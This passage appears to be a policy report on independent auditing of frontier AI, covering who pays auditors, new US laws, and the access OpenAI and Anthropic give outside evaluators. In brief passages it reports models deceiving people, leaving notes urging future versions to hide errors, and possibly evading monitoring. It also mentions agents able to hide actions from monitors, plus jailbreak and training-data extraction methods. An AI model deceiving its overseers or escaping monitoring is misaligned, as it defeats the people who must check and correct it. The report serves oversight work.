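The US House transportation committee's majority staff found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Some of the authorised representatives knew about this result, but nobody told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

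Delegation wasn't necessarily the cause of the crashes. Boeing also withheld information from the FAA's own engineers, and the United States had certified many safe aircraft with the help of manufacturers' employees. But the representatives had knowledge that the FAA lacked, and their position made that knowledge hard to use. In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve each representative, and it prohibited manufacturers from interfering with the representatives' work.

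### Who could check an AI developer

AI developers already have employees who test their models and safeguards. The easiest reform is to have such a team report to a committee of the board instead of to the managers whose work it checks. This might protect the team from pressure by a product manager trying to meet a launch date, but the company would still set the team's salaries and budget, and the directors may be just as eager to launch.

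A rival developer has the expertise to test a company's models and doesn't need that company's fees. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. Anthropic's researchers concluded that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall, though they were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The favorable finding on o3 suggests that they weren't simply trying to make a competitor look bad.

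Still, each company depended on the other for access to its models, and could expect to receive a harsh report if it wrote one. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic withdrew another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, and OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the exchange. Even so, it illustrates how easily competition could end such an arrangement. Rivals may also share assumptions about which dangers matter and an interest in avoiding regulation.

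In most outside assessments of advanced AI, the developer invites or hires the assessor. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, to supply evaluators who would work inside Anthropic. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already restricts such combinations in US financial auditing by barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule for AI that would bar assessors from selling advice on fixing the faults they find.

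Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that private firms will do much of this work but want stronger safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the developer, use standard contracts that make it harder for the developer to shop around, and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry jobs. The paper also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. This concern about how audits are usually paid for is more persuasive because some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and so have a commercial or institutional interest in more auditing.

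Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that AI companies would have to pay into by law, with fees on a sliding scale, but without choosing their assessors. An oversight body would decide which groups qualify as independent verification organisations (IVOs), which check AI systems against stated criteria. A separately governed administrator would then invite qualified IVOs to bid for each job, and a committee would oversee the choice. The company could object if the selected IVO had a conflict of interest or lacked a qualification, but it could not pick a replacement.

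The administrator would pay the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, and the amount would not depend on whether the results were favourable or how many failures it found. Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original assessor could veto.

The plan resembles the Gujarat system, except that a committee assigns the jobs instead of a random draw. A committee can match jobs to expertise, whereas a random draw might send a specialist in school software to examine a model's hacking skills. But using a committee also brings back some of the incentive to seek repeat business, because IVOs would want to please it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotating jobs among equally qualified IVOs, which would reduce this incentive.

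Existing institutions are only partial models for such a fund. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies, collects compulsory fees from those companies. But the companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the board is a precedent for funding a supervisor but not for assigning auditors. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority comes closer, because it can order a bank to pay for an expert review and can appoint the expert itself.

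Voluntary funding is less secure. Meta set up a trust, initially worth $130 million over six years, for the Oversight Board that reviews its decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, and trustees must consent before a board member's contract ends. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

Taxpayers fund a government institute such as Britain's AISI, so it does not need the developer's fees, but ministers decide its priorities. In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a stronger focus on crime and national security. An institute without legal powers also needs developers to give it access voluntarily, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed may not welcome a damaging report.

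| Watcher | Who appoints it | Who pays | Whom it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team reporting to the board | The developer | The developer | Executives and directors |
| Rival developer | The two companies, by agreement | Each company bears its own costs | The rival, for access and fair treatment in return |
| Firm hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, for fees and future work |
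| IVO paid from a pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | The administrator, and the legislature that sets the rules |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers for money and priorities, and often developers for access |

### The rules in early December 2026

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary status for IVOs and gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an IVO is free of the assessed company's control and doesn't depend on it for operations or management. The IVO may accept the company's money at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its size can depend on the result.

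This rule prohibits paying for a particular finding. It does not remove the $80,000 incentive in the example above, because the company may still hire a different IVO next time. Official designation doesn't remove it either, as the credit rating agencies showed. The agency could reduce the incentive by treating a pattern of lenient reports as grounds for suspending an IVO, since the law allows suspension for conduct that calls the IVO's objectivity into question. But the agency would need a way to recheck the IVO's work, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

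SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, despite the CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But if someone sues a company over harm from its AI, a court may treat an audit that follows the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. This could encourage more companies to arrange audits, but it also gives them another reason to prefer a friendly auditor.

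The second law, AB 1405, regulates auditors more strictly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state. Covered audits assess the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* lists the main restrictions. Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or personal employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not evaluate their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company being audited within the past 12 months.

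Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and each report must describe the audit's scope and limitations. The state can remove an auditor from the register for violations and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants in good standing automatically satisfy some of the independence and reporting requirements, and their own professional board supervises them.

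On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster and publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two different deadlines for opening the auditor register, 1 May and 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on stronger measures, such as placing IVOs inside AI companies and having them verify the companies' risk assessments.

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) to undergo annual independent audits concerning catastrophic risks from 2028. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no public body that designates them. Developers would therefore presumably choose and pay their own auditors, and the strength of the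 independence requirement depends largely on whether an auditor who relies on a developer's fees counts as financially independent.

Connecticut instead passed a law in May 2026 creating a pilot, under which the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against standards the state sets. Participation is voluntary, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful.

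The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 but not yet law, would require very large frontier developers to undergo an assessment every six months by an IVO licensed by the Department of Commerce. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, so a typical developer might release three models between assessments. A separate federal draft from June would also rely on licensed IVOs. It would override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of willful misconduct. That protection might make an IVO less afraid to criticise a rich company, but it would also remove one of the penalties for careless work.

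The White House took a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord has four layers of oversight at each company: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) notes that the document fits on one page and that Trump described the approach as "self-policing".

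Under the Accord, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. The Accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single way to test models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. So the companies that choose and pay the auditors will also write the audit standards.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a firm that had helped to design its safeguards, another could hire a firm it had no ties to, and both would have kept their promise. A developer could also get a favourable report by leaving its largest risks out of the audit. Desai's company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. Her description of the gap is still accurate,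 at least for the Accord's own text.

The companies have since agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that, after a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the White House said the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and their board committees "will aim" to meet by that date.

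| Rule | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | What is compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an IVO; the state designates IVOs | The company may pay, but not according to the result | No audits; criteria for IVOs due by 1 May 2027 under the governor's order |
| California AB 1405 | The company, from registered auditors | Usually the company; disqualifying interests barred | Registration of auditors from 1 January 2029 |
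| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer; auditor must be "financially independent" | Annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
| Connecticut pilot | The company, from up to five IVOs approved by the state | Presumably the company | Nothing for companies; law passed in May 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Unsettled; Department of Commerce licenses IVOs | Unsettled | Assessments every six months, if Congress passes it |
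| White House Accord | The company | The company | Nothing by law; companies promise to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |

No measure in force assigns assessors or pays them from a common fund, so none would reproduce the change that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

### Objections to the new auditors

Some critics think even a well-funded assessor could be too close to the industry. In the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen and colleagues describe "much cultural or social entanglement" between current evaluators and employees of AI companies. The two groups know each other and have similar ideas about which risks matter. A waiting period can keep someone from auditing a former employer for a year, but it doesn't change how that person thinks about AI.

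Recruiting assessors from other fields would help. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include experts in the setting where a system operates, such as teaching. They also want each IVO to record its plan before testing begins, so that a later change of scope is visible. But they concede that political or ideological bias is much harder to detect than a financial interest, and they leave the problem to further research.

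Government control can also lead to capture. A state agency that designates IVOs could favour those that share its politics, or drop one that criticised a company the government relies on. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the body in charge could be independent of government, like ABET, the non-profit that accredits American engineering degrees. They also suggest that different bodies write the rules, approve the IVOs and conduct the evaluations. Brundage and colleagues likewise want a non-profit to supervise auditors, though the government would approve its standards.

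These proposals would make it harder for one company or politician to control the result. They would also require several new institutions, and someone would have to appoint the members of each. A small state might reasonably prefer one adequately funded regulator, even a less independent one, to five independent bodies with no funding.

A more immediate problem is that few people are qualified to evaluate AI systems, and many of them already work for the companies as staff or contractors. If Illinois's compulsory audits begin before enough independent people can do the work, developers may get hurried checks from firms new to the subject. Kalkar and colleagues propose introducing requirements gradually and letting several small IVOs combine their expertise. They also propose testing evaluators by slipping simulated cases into their ordinary work, as a company might test a reviewer with false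 invoices.

The Gujarat trial is somewhat encouraging, because firms that had been filing false reports did much better work once their incentives changed. However, those firms already knew how to measure smoke. For many questions about AI, nobody has shown that the available tests measure what they are supposed to. Kalkar and colleagues would let an IVO report that it lacked sufficient evidence or a reliable method, which is better than forcing it to pass or fail the system.

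Kalkar and colleagues' other main objection is that the Illinois law and the federal proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which, by their account, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants would not meet that test. They therefore want IVOs to assess AI where people use it and to judge each use separately. The same model might need an independent assessment when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails.

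There is a case for starting with the worst risks, because a developer can't compensate people for a disaster on that scale and a small profession could audit the few frontier developers. In a survey by Smith, McKenzie and Jones that Kalkar and colleagues cite, respondents found IVOs most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse. That would cover more than catastrophes, since a medical diagnosis or the loss of a home can also be hard to reverse. Brundage and colleagues propose a middle course, in which auditors examine only the most advanced developers but look at a wider range of harms, including self-harm and addiction to AI.

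Audits of everyday AI uses aren't necessarily useful either. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology. Even an auditor with no ties to the employer would have had to work within that scope.

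## How much access outside assessors get, and on what terms

An assessor can't find faults in records it never sees, no matter who pays it. Anyone with an account can question a finished AI model, but the answers reveal little about how the developer trained it or what it does inside the company. An assessor who reads the developer's logs and talks to its staff can learn much more, but works in the developer's offices, often on the developer's computers, under an agreement the developer can refuse to sign.

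### What each level of access reveals

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that audits of leading AI systems had relied mostly on black-box access, in which the assessor can only query the model and see its outputs. With white-box access, the assessor can also inspect and alter the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set during training). "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model, including its training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

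For present purposes it helps to divide the last category further, because training records, records of internal use and conversations with staff reveal different errors. An assessor of the invoice agent might find the following:

| Access | An error it could reveal | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The agent pays a duplicate invoice | Faults that appear only in rare cases |
| Model internals | A certain phrase makes the agent pay anything | How the agent learned to react to the phrase |
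| Training records | Training rewarded quick approvals, even wrong ones | Whether the agent has lost the company money |
| Internal use | The agent paid 40 wrong invoices in March, despite warnings | Why nobody acted on the warnings |
| Staff | A manager told the team to ignore the warnings | Whether that account is true, unless records support it |

An assessor who can only query a system needs luck or a good guess to find a rare fault. If a fault affects a share f of cases, n random tests have a 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ chance of revealing it. If the dangerous phrase appears on one invoice in 100,000, then 10,000 tests have about a 10% chance of revealing the fault, and reaching 95% would take about 300,000. Tests can prove that the agent has a fault if it makes a wrong payment, but they can't rule one out.

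The version an assessor tests may also differ from the one people use. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Britain's AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's account of the fix.

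Access to a model's internals, known as white-box access, makes the search for faults more efficient. An assessor who has the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would alter the output, and use the results to search for an input that triggers a fault. The assessor can also train the model a little further. If a model refuses to write harmful code, an assessor who can only query it sees just the refusal, but a short round of extra training may remove the refusal and reveal that the model could write the code all along. Casper and colleagues regard both methods as strong reasons for white-box access. Such access still has limits, because researchers can explain only part of what happens inside a large model.

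Training records help explain where a behaviour came from. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. If the finished model leaves no such notes, an assessor who can only query it can't tell whether training removed the behaviour or taught the model to conceal it better.

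METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had closely monitored its internal use of the model and told METR about the incidents it found, some of which involved attempts to deceive people or get around restrictions. METR (2026) warned that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade the monitoring. It concluded that tests before release cannot rule this out without "deep access to internal systems".

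The events before the Hugging Face attack show why the last two kinds of access matter. Records of internal use would have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents were using in May, which an assessor would not have found by querying a public model. But the records might not have explained why the staff on call in June let the evaluation continue, and an assessor would probably have had to ask them.

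### Conditions that protect secrets and conditions that shape findings

Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards, and an evaluator who later joined a rival could bring trade secrets with them. Casper and colleagues suggest several precautions. The developer could run the assessor's programs on its own servers, so the weights never leave, or give the assessor a secure room on site. Confidentiality agreements would add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing.

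OpenAI tried a similar arrangement from 21 July to 11 August 2026 with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They still found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions out of OpenAI's monitoring.

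The restrictions on publication were a bigger problem for outsiders. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the two groups could not independently disclose what it redacted. OpenAI said it had since fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

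Escorting an assessor and requiring a locked-down laptop may slow the work, but these measures protect secrets without determining the assessor's conclusions. A developer has more influence over the findings if it chooses which records the assessor sees, which employees the assessor may interview, or which evidence the public sees. This selection weakens what we earlier called independence of evidence, even if the assessor takes no money and every record is genuine.

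### OpenAI's four agreements

Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports that on 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on leading AI companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give such access. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

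Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and thezvi quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo at length. The account below draws on these and on press reports, and is much more complete for Transluce and Apollo than for the other two.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
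| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Unknown | Six weeks from early December | Unknown |
| Payment | Unknown | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unknown |
| Approval of assessors | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI must approve each person | Unknown |
| Access to employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Unknown | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Goodfire works with OpenAI's researchers; limits unknown |
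| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI redacts confidential information | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| What may not be published | Information from staff conversations, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Unknown | Results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Unknown |
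| Appeal | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's executives and a board committee | Unknown |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt.)

As an outside assessor, Apollo will get selected unreleased models, saved copies from different stages of training, the relevant training data and records of suspicious behaviour. It will use them to assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to undermine their safeguards and that models have not tried to do so inside OpenAI. A tester who could only query the finished model could not properly assess either of these two claims.

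OpenAI can limit what evidence Apollo gets. Access covers agreed claims and particular models and periods. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI may withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when sharing it is technically infeasible, but has agreed not to conceal data merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful but hard to check, because Apollo usually can't judge why OpenAI withheld a record without seeing it.

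Suppose an OpenAI employee tells Apollo that the company switched off a monitoring tool for a week in March. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI formally confirms the claim. If the logs don't settle it and OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the employee said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of facts that only its staff know.

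Transluce will have about six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and it can use some of its own tests. It may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says these conditions are "not comparable" to employee-level access.

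Transluce controls what its report says, apart from the redactions and a ban on publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The ban matters because a company's most capable models are often ones it has not yet released. If Transluce finds that such a model deceives its testers, it can tell OpenAI and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete findings, but it cannot tell the public.

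The same committee hears Transluce's complaints about access or redactions if OpenAI's executives don't resolve them. Transluce can also go to it directly. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Transluce describes it as independent. But this report's wide definition of the system counts the committee as part of OpenAI, so by that definition Transluce has no outside body to appeal to.

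METR's assessment covers a single training run, but METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI admits in a footnote that the assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

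### Is this "employee-like access"?

Many safety researchers don't think OpenAI's new AI safety program will be enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she says that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

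If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage employees who have something awkward to report, especially since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

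Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and sets different terms for each of them. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but the terms the assessors published support much of the criticism. The article also cites METR's October recommendation that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

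Thezvi adds that none of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This may be the most important gap. Assessors could find that a training run was sound and the monitoring worked, yet miss that managers had ignored a warning or skipped a required test.

OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce plan to hold a longer assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models.

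Some of this defence is fair. Many employees of a large company can't open every file, and Apollo may see more training data on its chosen subject than most OpenAI staff do. But Altman promised employee-like access, and an employee normally stays longer than six weeks and can talk to colleagues without asking the company first. OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. They may well do so, since the Accord does not require employee-like access.

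### What Anthropic has promised and what it has done

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic promises embedded evaluators access "comparable to an employee's". Evaluators would watch models develop during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak directly to employees. They would also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, a task that none of OpenAI's four agreements includes.

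Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes testing safeguards and trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work directly at first, though it wants pooled or government funding in the long run. The partnership isn't exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that Anthropic planned to name other evaluators within weeks.

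Anthropic's plan, as described, would give assessors broader access than OpenAI has offered. But Anthropic acknowledged that many details were unsettled, including what evaluators should see and how they should report it. Access "comparable to an employee's" may or may not include internal messages, conversations without approval, or a right to publish bad news about an unreleased model. OpenAI has drawn more detailed criticism partly because its assessors published more of their terms.

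On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wanted to exclude organisations that do other significant business with the AI company, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture might not meet that condition, since it also helps businesses adopt Claude.

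METR has completed a study with extensive access to Anthropic's internal information. It interviewed employees and reviewed about 11 weeks of internal data, from mid-August to late October, including test scores for unreleased models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though they were uncertain and disagreed among themselves.

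ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said this work began well before the September commitment and is separate from it. The work therefore doesn't show that Anthropic has kept that commitment, but it does show what terms Anthropic has accepted from an outside assessor.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could discuss and which it could not.

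Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that explaining exactly what caused the speedup could show rivals how to reproduce it and increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable concern, but removing the information also protects Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers who can't see the evidence can't judge how much of the redaction was necessary for safety.

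Readers of the public version of an earlier Anthropic report missed details that METR saw in the private version. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

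The public statement may have been true, since Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could describe 1.3 or 1.97, and only someone with the private version could tell readers how close the estimate was to 2.

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument using non-public material and published its conclusion that the report did not adequately support it. So receiving confidential information from a developer doesn't always prevent an assessor from disagreeing in public.

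METR depends on AI companies' goodwill. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, including for its own research and engineering. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

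### Google and Meta

Google and Meta took part in an assessment that METR ran in early 2026. Each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was improving.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies therefore controlled much of the evidence the public report could include, though METR decided the final wording.

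METR reviewed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the review periodically rather than wait for a new product, so it can study models before the public can use them. But a periodic review of agreed material is still different from having an assessor on site who can follow an unexpected lead. The review also does not show that Google or Meta has promised the embedded access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September.

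### Publishing the limits of one's own access

A main conclusion of Casper and colleagues' paper is that readers can't properly judge an assessment without knowing what access the assessor had. Suppose an assessor asks the invoice company for ten months of logs, receives eight, and reports no serious faults in "the logs provided". This is true, but a reader may assume that the assessor saw all the logs. If the assessor states that the company refused to hand over the logs for March and April, the reader can at least ask why.

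The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, on the minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Transluce has also promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Such disclosure makes it harder for a developer to restrict access unnoticed, though it does not give an assessor more access.

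The right to disclose a restriction is important even if the assessor can't publish the hidden material. METR and Redwood had no right to disclose redactions in their summer pilot at OpenAI, so readers of their summary could not tell what OpenAI had removed. METR had that right at Anthropic. Apollo and Transluce have versions of this right in their new agreements, and Apollo will also list questions it could not assess.

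A list of redactions can still make a report look more complete than it is, because a company that summarises its evidence may reveal as little as one that blacks it out. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR notes that it was not asked to comment on any specific redactions in Anthropic's February report. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey. METR tried to mark where its own conclusions depended on such evidence, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

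Disclosure also works only if somebody reacts to it. A developer that expects only a few days of bad press may accept the criticism rather than release the records. If a law or contract required certain access, the same disclosure could prove a breach, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes are voluntary.

### Researchers who need no permission

Some researchers avoid these agreements and test AI products as ordinary users. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru ran photographs through three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but for at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru could find this without seeing the code because they had a balanced set of photographs and knew the right answers.

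Queries can sometimes reveal part of the training data. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it print passages it had memorised. They recovered more than 10,000 such passages with about $200 worth of queries. They told OpenAI about the weakness and waited 90 days before publishing.

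Open-weight models also give outsiders access to internals. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used these internals to find strings of text that defeated the models' safeguards. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other closed models. The researchers were helped by the tendency of models to share weaknesses, which also makes models poor checkers of each other.

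Outsiders can also study the traces that agents leave on the internet, as Transluce did in the Canadian case. They can publish without a developer's approval, so most of the conditions described above don't apply to them. But they generally can't see internal models, training records or failed tests.

Outside researchers also run a legal risk. To test a safeguard, a researcher usually has to try to break it. Many companies' terms of service forbid that, and the company can close the researcher's account. When the film artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney could produce near copies of film scenes, Midjourney banned him. In the United States, researchers may worry about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers, and about copyright rules against bypassing technical locks.

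Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has had a policy of not charging people under the computer fraud law for good-faith security research. But the policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is less clear whether it covers someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias rather than a security flaw. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on the trustworthiness of AI from a copyright rule, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, not from the rule.

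Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose two voluntary protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, an AI company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing weaknesses. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also protect their accounts from suspension. A researcher with only the legal promise could still lose access halfway through a study.

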